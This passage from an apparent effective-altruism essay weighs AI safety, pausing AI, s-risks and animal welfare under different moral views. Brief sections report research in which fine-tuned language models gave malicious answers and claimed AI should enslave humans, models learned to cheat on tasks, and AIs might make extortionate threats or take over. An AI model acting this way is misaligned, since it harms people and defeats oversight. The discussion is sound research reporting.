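Greater wealth alone justifies a large gamble on superintelligence only if very rich people still gain a lot from becoming richer. Longer life is a stronger reason, because an extra year is worth a lot even to someone who is already very rich. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when AI in Jones's model also lowers death rates.

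Jones's main variables do not include a pause for safety research. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added growth without AI and safety progress during a pause to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Jones later studied safety spending, which, unlike a pause, lowers the risk without postponing the benefits.

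### What this does to the ranking

Longer lives would increase the value of aid as well as of AI safety work. In the reference case, AI safety work saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each person saved lived another 1,400 years, that would be 1.1 billion years of life instead of 32 million. But a child saved from malaria would also have a 90% chance of living that long, assuming the child survives until superintelligence is launched and the life-extending treatment reaches poor countries. The 200,000 lives saved by aid would then be worth about 250 million years. AI safety work's advantage over aid would grow from about 2.7 times to about 4.4 times, but aid would still save more years of life if safety work were ten times less effective than assumed.

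The length of any delay matters much more. If $1 billion of safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 9.99% but also postpones a successful launch by five days, the deaths in those five days cancel the benefit. Research that makes systems safer without delaying them is still valuable, as are tests that make a short pause more productive. A campaign for delay is harder to justify. At the real death rate, a one-year pause helps people alive today only if it cuts a 10% risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. On the total view, with a future of a million years, a reduction of roughly one in a million would be enough.

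A one-year pause could plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe by the required 0.7 percentage points, especially just before deployment. A thirty-year pause would have to reduce it by far more than 10 points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 10%. On this view, such a long pause makes sense only for someone who thinks catastrophe is much more likely than that, or who expects medicine to extend life without superintelligence. With a starting risk of 99% and 10% safety progress a year, even Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of 16 years.

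The same reasoning makes speeding up AI a rival cause to making it safe, but companies already have strong commercial reasons to hurry, so a donor's money would probably add little. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. If such actors respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, spreading those techniques may not lower the risk at all, which would weaken the case for safety research.

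## If reducing suffering comes first, is preventing extinction still a goal?

Unlike person-affecting views, suffering-focused views can count everyone who will ever live. But on these views, the 100 trillion future lives in the reference case may not be worth securing, because some would be terrible and the happy ones may not make up for them.

### How much happiness makes up for misery

Under strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering affects the value of an outcome. Lexical views allow that happiness is good but hold that no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond a certain intensity. Others accept the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that people who accept the Asymmetry can still care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving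 their pain. The mildest views just give severe suffering extra weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies the worst outcomes AI could cause, writes in *About us* that suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness".

One motive for the stricter views is to avoid a conclusion raised as an objection in Karnofsky's dialogue, that enough barely good lives could make up for vast agony. Giving suffering extra weight only raises the number of lives needed. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, a hundred times as many barely good lives will still make up for the agony. Lexical views avoid this, but their defenders must explain why one case of extreme agony should outweigh any amount of bliss.

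Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls a view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Gloor thinks a view qualifies if it counts relieving extreme suffering as about 100, or maybe 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Below that threshold, the recommendation depends on details. People find this weight hard to judge because presumably nobody has felt either extreme. Most would say that the worst pain they know is stronger than the best pleasure, but evolution may explain that. An animal that could give itself endless pleasure would stop looking for food, so natural selection would have worked against that ability, and technology might one day make such bliss possible. Others think happiness will always lack the urgency of extreme suffering, however intense it becomes.

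*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) argues that reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than one's exchange rate. This rate is the amount of happiness one thinks is needed to make up for one unit of suffering.

Suppose that 99% of the 100 trillion future lives are happy and 1% are miserable to the same degree. The table shows the value, in happy lives, of cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10,000, assuming extinction would leave nobody at all.

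| Happy lives needed to make up for one miserable life | Net value of the future | Value of the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 trillion | 9.8 billion |
| 10 | 89 trillion | 8.9 billion |
| 100 | −1 trillion | −100 million |
| 1,000 | −901 trillion | −90 billion |

The same cut in risk saves an expected 800,000 people alive today, far too few to change the sign in the last two rows. On a lexical view, no ratio is high enough if some of the misery is extreme.

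Someone with the same exchange rate but more optimism about the future could conclude the opposite. Some prominent members of the effective altruism movement told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. At that ratio, survival would be good even if one miserable life cancelled a thousand happy ones. Althaus and Gloor agree that happiness will probably predominate, perhaps by a wide margin, but think that a ratio of a million reflects overconfidence and wishful thinking. They also think that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so a typical future may be much worse than the average. Gloor guesses that near-ideal futures are about 40 times less likely than futures in which civilisation spreads through space with much less happiness. These are all personal estimates, and the result of the test depends heavily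 on them.

### Vast suffering and extinction

S-risks are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Althaus and Gloor define them relative to all the future suffering that people could influence, so a future can be wonderful on the total view and still contain an s-risk. Suppose there were 10 billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, but 10 million billion billion unhappy ones in total. Preventing their misery would still be a huge task.

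Gloor argues that people who focus on reducing suffering should work on preventing vast future suffering instead of trying to create a paradise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on much as it does today, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, and a 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and creates a million times as much suffering. Cutting the probability of the second outcome by one percentage point would then prevent 100,000 times as much suffering as turning the first outcome into a paradise. This comparison assumes that someone can foreseeably change the odds of such a distant disaster, and people who doubt this may prefer to relieve suffering that is happening now.

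Human extinction would prevent most of this suffering if nothing replaced humanity, since nobody from Earth would then settle space. Gloor therefore sees little reason for a suffering-focused donor to fund work against engineered pandemics or nuclear war. But most such disasters would leave survivors, and Gloor puts the chance that they would only delay space settlement at roughly 80% to 93%. A recovered civilisation might have worse values than ours, or fiercer arms races, which is a reason to prevent the disaster. Gloor weighs this against the 10–20% increase in the likelihood of space settlement if no such disasters happened, and concludes, without much confidence, that preventing them raises s-risks on balance.

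A pandemic sets technology back, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist and would probably spread through space to gather resources for its goals. AI safety work can therefore matter a great deal to someone who sees no value in humanity's survival as such. Its value to them depends on whether a future controlled by AI would contain more suffering than one controlled by people.

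### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

An AI indifferent to suffering might cause it as a side effect. It might run enormous numbers of programs as workers, researchers or overseers, and if those programs could suffer, it would have no reason to spare them if doing so set back its goals even slightly. It might also simulate the evolution of life in detail to predict what other civilisations are like, creating generations of animals that starve and eat one another. DiGiovanni compares this to factory farming, which inflicts suffering to produce cheap food.

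Philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer. Gloor argues that even a 5% chance that it can suffer matters, because there could be so many digital minds.

Suffering can also be deliberate. An AI that isn't cruel could still threaten to create suffering to extract concessions from a rival that wants to prevent it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes how even capable AIs could end up in conflict by accident. For example, two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can bind its successor to demand 60% of it. Checking what the other has done takes time, so both may commit before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

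Power might also fall to someone who wants others to suffer. Sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, so cruel people may be unusually manipulative and keen on power. Advanced AI could help a cruel ruler stay in control indefinitely. AI systems might also acquire such traits in training. In an experiment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave language models extra training in writing insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions in up to half of cases, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and about 16% of its answers on the same evaluation were misaligned. These results show that a malicious character can emerge by accident, but they are weak evidence of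 what a far more capable system would do with real power.

Partly successful alignment could also produce a worse result than complete failure, which researchers call a near miss. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would rarely aim to create it. But if developers have almost taught an AI to care about suffering, a small error could make it try to increase suffering instead. In a harmless case at OpenAI, a bug trained a language model to produce outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. The error could also be subtler, such as when an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible misunderstands what makes a mind happy. Gloor thinks most flawed attempts at alignment would cause no more suffering than complete failure, but that the worst might cause more than the average s-risk.

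Each of these scenarios is speculative, and intelligent beings usually have little reason to want more suffering. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of the scenarios has to happen, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will occur. If there were ten independent scenarios with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. But these scenarios are not independent, because most of them require that software can suffer and that someone gains control of enormous computing resources. If either assumption is false, most of the risk disappears.

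### Why alignment work could help or harm

An aligned AI that cares about suffering would avoid causing it as a side effect. Gloor expects it to run fewer or cruder simulations, for example, and to accept slightly less efficient workers if they were happier. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor described superintelligence as both a possible cause of s-risks and a possible cure.

But the skills that make AI obedient would also help a cruel ruler control it. People with ordinary human values might do harm too, if their love of wild nature led them to spread it to other planets without relieving the suffering of the animals there. They might also fix an AI's idea of suffering too early and leave out, say, insect-like digital minds. If an AI shared human values, its rivals could threaten to harm the things it cares about. Finally, partial progress on alignment makes near misses more likely.

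Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Suppose again that a future under human control contains 1 trillion miserable lives, and that only suffering counts. If a misaligned AI would create 2 trillion, cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 prevents 100 million miserable lives in expectation. If the AI would create half a trillion, the same work adds 50 million. Even in the first case, the gain disappears if the work also adds about a one-in-a-million chance that all 100 trillion lives are miserable. Nobody can estimate these quantities well enough to say whether the work does good or harm.

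Gloor judges alignment work to be neutral or slightly good when researchers give little attention to the worst cases, and very good when they give them a lot. DiGiovanni is more doubtful and thinks alignment work in general is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks. A donor's effect may be small in either direction, since AI companies would try to align their systems anyway.

### The AI work that suffering-focused researchers favour

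Gloor recommends building AI systems that accept correction, rather than trying to give early systems a complete set of human values. A limited system that prevents arms races could give people more time to get the rest right. Gloor also ranks AI policy very highly, because careful and cooperative development seems good on nearly every moral view. DiGiovanni also recommends research on cooperation between AI systems, and better security at AI companies to keep malevolent people from seizing control.

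One of the two projects the Center on Long-Term Risk currently concentrates on studies the "personas" of language models, meaning bundles of related traits. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the project has recently narrowed its focus to malevolent personas. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that if AI does turn out misaligned, an indifferent system would be much better than a spiteful or sadistic one. One technique to come out of this work is inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, which gives the model less reason to change its character to fit the data. When they remove the instruction, the trait appears much less often. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Anthropic found the method effective at preventing misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat on their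 tasks.

The other project is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to simulate a war and abide by the outcome instead of fighting. An AI could also give its successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that rivals threaten the new goal instead. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. Even a rule that seems prudent, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, would block a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had left no humans to ask.

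The field is tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk set out to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget, and says it has too few staff to move quickly on safe Pareto improvements. An extra dollar may therefore do more good here than in better-staffed AI safety work, though the field may also be small because work that clearly helps is hard to find. Some of the work would appeal to donors with other moral views. Warncke, Riché and Tan, who work at the center, argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk.

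### Is humanity's survival good in expectation?

Whether it is good to lower extinction risk at all is the subject of a long dispute. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that our descendants will probably be better informed than we are and have the means to act on values that we would endorse after reflection. They also offer reasons meant to persuade people who put suffering first:

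- If humanity died out, other beings might settle the same region of space and behave worse.
- Our descendants might relieve suffering on other planets.
- Work against extinction also prevents lesser disasters and encourages international cooperation.

DiGiovanni, in a detailed reply to them, is less confident that the future will reflect kind values. The values that spread best will come to dominate, and these are not necessarily the kindest. Utopia also requires many things to go right together, while it takes very little to cause a great deal of suffering. And on a suffering-focused view, even widespread happiness elsewhere may not make up for the misery.

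The argument about other settlers depends on how likely they are and how much worse they would be. If there is a 20% chance that someone else would settle space after human extinction, human settlement is the lesser evil only if the other settlement would be more than five times as bad. Nobody has met another civilisation, so there is no evidence for such figures. The hope of rescuing beings on other planets also depends on a guess. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that our descendants will put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into the reverse, while DiGiovanni puts the ratio at ten at most, which is low enough to change the conclusion. Human expansion could also add to the suffering of wild animals. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people would fill a million planets with wildlife adds as much wild-animal suffering, in expectation, as exists on Earth.

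DiGiovanni accepts that survival is probably good if happiness and suffering count about equally. The disagreement is partly about moral weights, so better forecasts alone would not settle it. DiGiovanni concludes only that improving the quality of the future is a better bet than making survival more likely.

Moral uncertainty might still favour survival, because later generations can decide for themselves whether to spread through space, but Gloor thinks people overrate this argument. If wise and careful people control the future, they will avoid most of the suffering without our help. The main danger is that such people lose control, and then the option to choose is worth nothing. Gloor still gives the argument some weight, because later generations will know more and may discover moral considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

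### Why suffering-focused authors do not want extinction

These authors reject any attempt to make extinction more likely. One reason is that most people want humanity to continue, and a group that worked against this would waste effort in a conflict that leaves both sides worse off. DiGiovanni gives the example of two groups lobbying for and against space exploration. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to compromise. Violence or sabotage would also discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Althaus and Gloor suggest that people who fear s-risks should leave protecting humanity's survival to others and concentrate on what could go wrong if it does survive.

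An attempt to cause extinction would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about suffering, because it could kill billions of people and also raise s-risks. Gloor estimates that a global catastrophe would probably leave survivors who eventually rebuilt, perhaps with worse values and more conflict than before.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to prevent extinction, since someone who is only fairly sure of a suffering-focused view has to allow that extinction might be an immense loss. Gloor admits that the low value these views give to preventing extinction is counterintuitive enough to drive many people to other moral positions, but thinks someone can give suffering high priority without accepting this conclusion. Morality may also include a duty to respect other people's life goals, most of which depend on there being a future.

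## Should someone focused on suffering work on AI or on suffering happening now?

People who prioritize reducing suffering can still disagree about which suffering to fight. One donor funds research on how to stop advanced AI from causing misery on a vast scale, while another pays to get hens out of cages this year. Baumann (2020) points out in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that the first donor must also believe that we should mainly try to improve the long-term future, and that preventing the worst outcomes does more good than improving average ones.

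### The case for s-risks

The main argument for working on AI is Gloor's, that an s-risk could involve so much suffering that making it slightly less likely would do more good than ending all of today's suffering. Baumann adds that the argument doesn't depend on space settlement, because Earth alone could hold vast numbers of beings able to suffer.

S-risks are also neglected, with fewer than 50 people working on them worldwide by 80,000 Hours' count. Brian Tomasik, who helped create the group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubted that this neglect would last. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik recalls thinking in 2012 that hardly anyone had considered the suffering of digital minds, and then finding many papers on artificial suffering. Baumann replies that later generations will probably work to avoid futures that are bad for everyone, but may do little about futures that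 are bad only for animals or software.

The third argument is that the effects could last. DiGiovanni warns that, within a few decades, powerful AI agents could permanently lock in goals that allow enormous suffering.

### The case for relieving suffering now

Donors can check whether work on present suffering succeeds. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* (2025) reviews a group that presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and estimates that its cage-free work helps about 11 hens per dollar. The Humane League's *Humane League Annual Report 2025* reports that 7.5 million hens were spared that year. In the United States, 46.4% of laying hens now live outside cages. *Welfare Footprint Project*, which describes an effort to measure how long farmed animals spend in pain, reports that a hen in an indoor aviary avoids an average of 275 hours of disabling pain and 2,313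 hours of milder pain.

The cost per hen is less certain than the benefit to each hen. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* gives only two hens per dollar, because it counts each hen moved out of a cage once. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, assumed that the campaigns also bring the change forward by some years and so help several flocks in turn. It multiplied the two hens by 6 to 15, cut the result by 70% because later money probably achieves less, and combined it with the evaluators' estimate. This gave about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The multiplier and the cut are both guesses, though about a process that people can observe.

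Nobody can observe an s-risk that research prevented, so s-risk researchers get little feedback on whether they are helping. Waiting also does more harm when the suffering is happening now. Hens caged this year will die before a donor who delays can help them, whereas people in fifty years might be better placed to prevent an s-risk, unless AI has already determined the outcome by then. Baumann suggests that donors who see no good opportunity to shape the long run could invest their money and spend it later.

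Some doubt that anyone can steer the far future. If it is very large, many people will shape it, and the more there are, the less influence each will have. Baumann notes that this could exactly cancel the size of the stakes, unless people today are in an unusual position. They might be, because earlier generations can affect later ones but not the other way round.

Tomasik considers the strongest objection that accepts expected-value reasoning to be a related argument that the larger the future, the less likely we are to be among the few who control it. But this objection succeeds only if it is almost certainly right, because even a 1% chance that our influence does not shrink in this way leaves the stakes enormous. Tomasik admits that this reply is a bet on a small chance of a huge payoff, and takes that as a sign that expected-value reasoning may be reaching its limits.

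Work on present suffering can have unforeseen effects too. Tomasik prefers reforms that improve farmed animals' lives to campaigns against eating meat, because nobody knows whether eating less meat would increase or reduce the suffering of wild animals. The Humane League itself lists increased egg consumption as a risk of badly designed reforms.

### A million dollars spent two ways

Rethink Priorities' central estimate implies that a $1 million campaign spares 10 million hens from cages. If each hen would have spent a year there, the campaign prevents 10 million years of caged life. The same money could instead fund research on an s-risk that would begin a century from now, in which a trillion minds suffer as badly as caged hens for a million years, a total of a billion billion years of suffering. The research would do as much good as the campaign if it lowered the chance of this future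 by 1 in 100 billion. Using the ends of Rethink Priorities' range moves this break-even point only to about 1 in 280 billion or 1 in 34 billion.

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Cut in probability that matches the hens |
|---|---|
| As stated | 1 in 100 billion |
| Only intense pain counts, and the future minds are always in it | 1 in 4 trillion |
| There is a 5% chance that the future minds can suffer | 1 in 5 billion |
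| Suffering counts 1% less for each year of delay | 1 in 3.7 million |
| Suffering more than a century away does not count | No cut is enough |
| Only the pain of the worst-off individual counts | The numbers of hens and minds drop out |

The second row uses Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate that a dollar prevents about 88 days of intense pain, or about 240,000 years per $1 million.

Fewer than 50 people work on s-risks, so $1 million is a large sum in this field. It seems easy to believe that it could change the chance of an s-risk by more than 1 in 100 billion, but harder to know whether it would raise or lower it. Suppose the research shifts the probability up or down by 1 in 10 million, the same rate per dollar that the reference case assumes for extinction. A donor should then choose the research over the hens if they are more than 50.005% confident that it lowers the risk.

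On an expected-value view, almost any reason to think that the research helps is enough to justify 50.005% confidence that it does. People who believe that long-run effects are unknowable reply that 50.005% has no better support than 49.995%. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and a companion essay work out what would follow if they were right. Someone might give 95% weight to the view that all consequences matter and 5% to the view that only reasonably foreseeable ones do. If nobody can tell which actions are better in the long run, the first view doesn't favor any action, so the choice depends on the second, despite its small weight.

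That does not always mean choosing to work on present suffering. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, which discounts later effects while the population grows, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. An s-risk from AI in this century would matter in both models. Vinding also doubts that we are completely clueless about the long-term effects of our actions.

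### Numbers, intensity and whose suffering counts

The s-risk wins the comparison mainly because it would have more victims, so it matters whether suffering adds up across individuals. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding describe two philosophers who think it doesn't, Richard Ryder and Joseph Mendola. Both give absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Ryder holds that what matters is the degree of pain of the "maximum sufferers", however many there are, so a trillion minds in pain would be no worse than one mind in the same pain.

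An s-risk could still matter greatly to Ryder if it contained worse pain than anything that would happen otherwise, but nobody knows whether digital minds could feel such pain. Cage-free campaigns also rank low on this view, because the pain they prevent mostly falls short of excruciating, the worst of Welfare Footprint's pain grades. A donor who agreed with Ryder would try to help torture victims, people with the most painful illnesses, or animals slaughtered while conscious.

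Someone who puts extreme suffering above any amount of mild suffering can still count how many people suffer it, and so judge a million people in agony worse than one. An s-risk involving agony on a large scale then becomes more important, as in the table's second row. Critics say this priority would force us to spend everything on a few narrow projects, but the Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches these questions, denies that this follows even in theory.

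Discounting future suffering has less effect than one might expect. A 1% annual discount shrinks the million-year catastrophe to the equivalent of about 37 years, yet cutting its probability by 1 in 3.7 million would still match the hen campaigns. A strict cut-off has a larger effect. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model in which each moral outlook has a weight between 0 and 1 for effects in each of six periods, the last starting 500 years from now. An outlook that gives the later periods zero weight ignores distant s-risks altogether. A presentist, who counts only beings alive now, would also reject most of the hen campaigns and pay for pain relief instead.

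How much a hen counts may not settle the matter either. If its suffering counts a tenth as much as the future minds' suffering, the break-even cut falls to 1 in a trillion. But people who doubt that hens matter much will often have the same doubts about software. If both count a tenth as much as before, the comparison between them doesn't change, and relieving severe human suffering becomes a higher priority relative to both.

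### Does helping animals now also lower s-risks?

The comparison so far assumes that campaigns for hens have no effect on the far future. Tomasik points out that every charity has such effects, intended or not. In one of Tomasik's examples, the future holds 10³⁸ beings living for 10 billion years, and a long-term charity is 1% better at improving their lives than a charity that also helps billions of animals now. The long-term charity does more good unless the chance of influencing that future is below about 1 in 10³⁷. But it does only 1% more, because nearly all the value of the other charity also comes from its long-term effects. Tomasik concludes that charities aimed at the far future are probably not even thousands of times better than other charities.

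Work on animals could have a good long-term effect by widening the range of beings that people care about. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* argued that most s-risks involve nonhuman minds, probably digital ones, and that a society used to taking more kinds of beings seriously would be more likely to protect them. Decisions about animals may also set precedents. Vinding's *The catastrophic rise of insect farming* suggests that when institutions approve insect farming now, they make it more likely that people will later harm small beings on an astronomical scale. In the worked example, if the $1 million spent on hens also lowered the s-risk by 1 in 100 billion, that side effect would be worth as much as all the cages avoided.

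Even so, the foundation ranked this work below its other recommendations for reducing s-risks. Tomasik quotes a commenter who thought it would be "a fairly major coincidence" if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make AI safe. The same doubt applies to helping hens, since a donor who wants people to care about digital minds could fund that work directly. Tomasik answers that there are many more short-term charities than long-term ones, so the best short-term ones might have unusually good side effects.

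The evidence that reforms spread concern is limited and comes from farming. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that companies' promises make stronger laws more likely, because the promises narrow the gap between what the industry does and what legislators will require. Critics worry that labels such as "humane" make shoppers complacent. The group thinks it is more plausible that reforms slightly reduce complacency, but it also finds the effects over the next 10 to 25 years hard to assess. Companies may also go back on their promises.

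None of this shows whether concern for hens extends to software. Vinding suspects that animal advocates have neglected insect farming because insects don't stir their emotions, and a computer program may stir them even less. Changes in moral attitudes may also come too late if AI locks in society's goals within a few decades. Some s-risks don't come from indifference. Wider moral concern would not sway a cruel ruler, and an AI that makes threats would have more to threaten if its rivals cared about more kinds of beings.

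### What suffering-focused authors choose

Most of these writers prioritize s-risks without dismissing work on present suffering. Baumann accepts moderate versions of the beliefs behind an s-risk focus and thinks work on s-risks is valuable, but "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". Baumann would put some effort into changes that look good in most futures, such as better political systems and fewer malevolent people in power.

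Vinding argues in *Distrusting salience* that people underrate future suffering because it is less vivid than present suffering. But in *Four reasons to help nearby insects*, Vinding (2022) also argues that someone whose main priority is s-risks has good reasons to help small animals nearby. Knutsson and Vinding suggest that such everyday help may reinforce norms and keep a person in the habit of reducing suffering. They see no need to choose between s-risks, animals and the worst-off humans, since a society that took severe suffering seriously would address all three. People can care about all three, but a donor still has to decide how to divide limited money among them.

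Tomasik's advice to others differs from Tomasik's own giving. In a 2022 note, reposted in Grilo's *Brian Tomasik on charity* (2024), Tomasik names the Center for Reducing Suffering as the best choice for reducing suffering in the long run, closely followed by the Center on Long-Term Risk. But Tomasik plans to donate personal wealth over time to animal welfare charities, with a preference for the Humane Slaughter Association, which tries to make slaughter less painful. The earlier essay describes a "spiritual" need to do something about clear cases of torture-level suffering in the short term, regardless of the calculation.

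The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, founded by Jonathan Leighton, began by working to relieve present human pain. It has campaigned for access to morphine in poorer countries and to psychedelic drugs that relieve cluster headaches, one of the most painful conditions known. It has since devoted more of its effort to persuading governments to prioritise preventing intense suffering, partly because it fears that a totalitarian state could use AI to make an uncompassionate system permanent. It also argues that an advanced AI might learn its values from how people treat one another and animals today, in which case relieving suffering now would also help protect the future.

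## Can AI come first for someone who is indifferent to extinction?

Many people who don't put suffering first still hold an extinction-indifferent view, on which the absence of future generations is no loss in itself. They would say that if everyone alive today had a long and happy life and chose to have no children, nobody would be worse off. On this view, the benefits of preventing extinction no longer include the 100 trillion future lives in the reference case. But if those people are going to exist anyway, how well they live may still matter a great deal.

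### Complaints from people who don't exist

Indifference to extinction is usually based on the Asymmetry, which many people accept without putting suffering first. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states it for extra people whose existence affects no one else. We ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may but don't have to if their lives would certainly be good. The rationale is that someone with a bad life has a complaint about our choice to create them, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

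Taken alone, the argument from complaints implies that we should welcome extinction. In one of Thomas's test cases, Adam, who stands for the present generation, has a good life whatever we do. We can add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Only Abel could complain, so it seems that we ought to add nobody. Any long future will contain some people like Abel, so the same reasoning applies to humanity's survival. Thomas does not find this reasoning compelling, and uses Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Eve's and Cain's good lives can't require us to create them, but they may make it permissible to create all three.

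The Asymmetry gives little guidance on choices between different groups of future people, and almost any large decision changes who is born. Suppose one policy leads to three people with lives barely worth living. Another makes Adam slightly worse off but leads to three different people with much better lives. On a "narrow" view we ought to choose the first policy, because only Adam could have a complaint, and it would be against the second. On a "wide" view it is better that whoever comes to exist fares well, so we ought to choose the second. If the lives under the first policy were bad, most narrow views would also favour the second, since three people would then have a complaint against the first.

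Thomas develops a wide version precise enough to calculate with. To compare two outcomes, we first compare the total welfare of the people who exist in both. We then match equal numbers of the people who exist in only one outcome and compare their welfare. Any people left over count only if their lives would be bad on balance. Suppose one future has 100 new people with an average welfare of 5, and another has 60 with an average of 7. Matching 60 people from each future favours the second, by 420 to 300, while the total view favours the first, by 500 to 420. When outcomes are uncertain, the same rule applies to expected numbers and expected welfare.

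This version is also "hard", meaning the present generation should not sacrifice anything just to add happy people to the future. But the present generation may have to make sacrifices so that later people live better.

The table applies these views to four AI disasters. In each row, as in the reference case, $1 billion of work lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 10,000, and 100 trillion people would have good lives if the disaster is avoided. The figures give the expected benefit in good lives. The same $1 billion spent on proven aid would still save 200,000 lives.

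| Disaster | Total view | Wide view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves nobody | 10 billion | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| AI kills everyone and creates 100 trillion minds with lives half as good | 5 billion | 5 billion | 800,000 |
| A dictator uses AI to make all later lives half as good | 5 billion | 5 billion | 0 |
| A dictator uses AI to make all later lives as bad as they would have been good | 20 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion |

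On the wide view, AI is 25,000 times ahead of aid in the middle two rows. The two would be equal only if the $1 billion lowered the probability of those disasters by only about four in a billion. On the narrow view, AI has an enormous lead only if the future might contain many bad lives.

The comparisons in the wide column are odd. Setting aside the people killed, an empty future is no worse than a splendid one, and a mediocre future is no worse than an empty one, yet a mediocre future is far worse than a splendid one. So the value of preventing a disaster depends on what would otherwise follow. Thomas notes a related problem with the Asymmetry, which may imply that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Thomas suggests borrowing from voting theory, where majority preferences can form the same kind of cycle.

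### What follows a takeover

An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to settle space, and Greaves and MacAskill expect it to want a large workforce, perhaps almost entirely of AIs. Those AIs' lives would matter if they could go well or badly.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that an AI takeover would probably change who runs civilisation without ending it. Anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the far future must therefore believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people probably do believe this. But then they are already judging which of two futures is better, and it is hard to see why they should refuse to do the same for, say, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

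Even a pandemic that killed every human might not leave our part of space empty for good. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived. If none did, there would be a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle the region. On the total view, such replacements could reduce the value of preventing human extinction by 75%. On a wide view, people who are indifferent to an empty future have a reason to care about human extinction if the replacements would have worse lives than our descendants. But that reason depends on comparing humans with unknown species. With AI, people have some influence over what the replacement would be like.

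### Surviving and flourishing

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes a separate case for working on the quality of the future. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, either by going extinct or by permanently losing control to AI. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing is below 10%, and he uses 80% and 10% as illustrative figures.

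If we have an 80% chance of surviving and the surviving future would be worth 10% of the best, making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. With the 10% risk in the reference case, the ratio between the two gains would be 81, and with Surviving at 99% and Flourishing at 1%, it would be 9,801.

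These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which no donor can do. At the illustrative figures, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight points of Surviving. A donor should still choose survival if the money needed to gain one point of Flourishing could instead gain more than eight points of Surviving. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark of priority".

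The low figure for Flourishing needs a defence, since a world without war or poverty sounds close to ideal. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a hundred billion happy, free people and list mistakes those people might never notice. They might own digital minds whose lives could have been far better. They might wrongly think that only bliss matters, and replace themselves with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, one low factor can ruin it. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, while the best feasible one is worth about 0.48.

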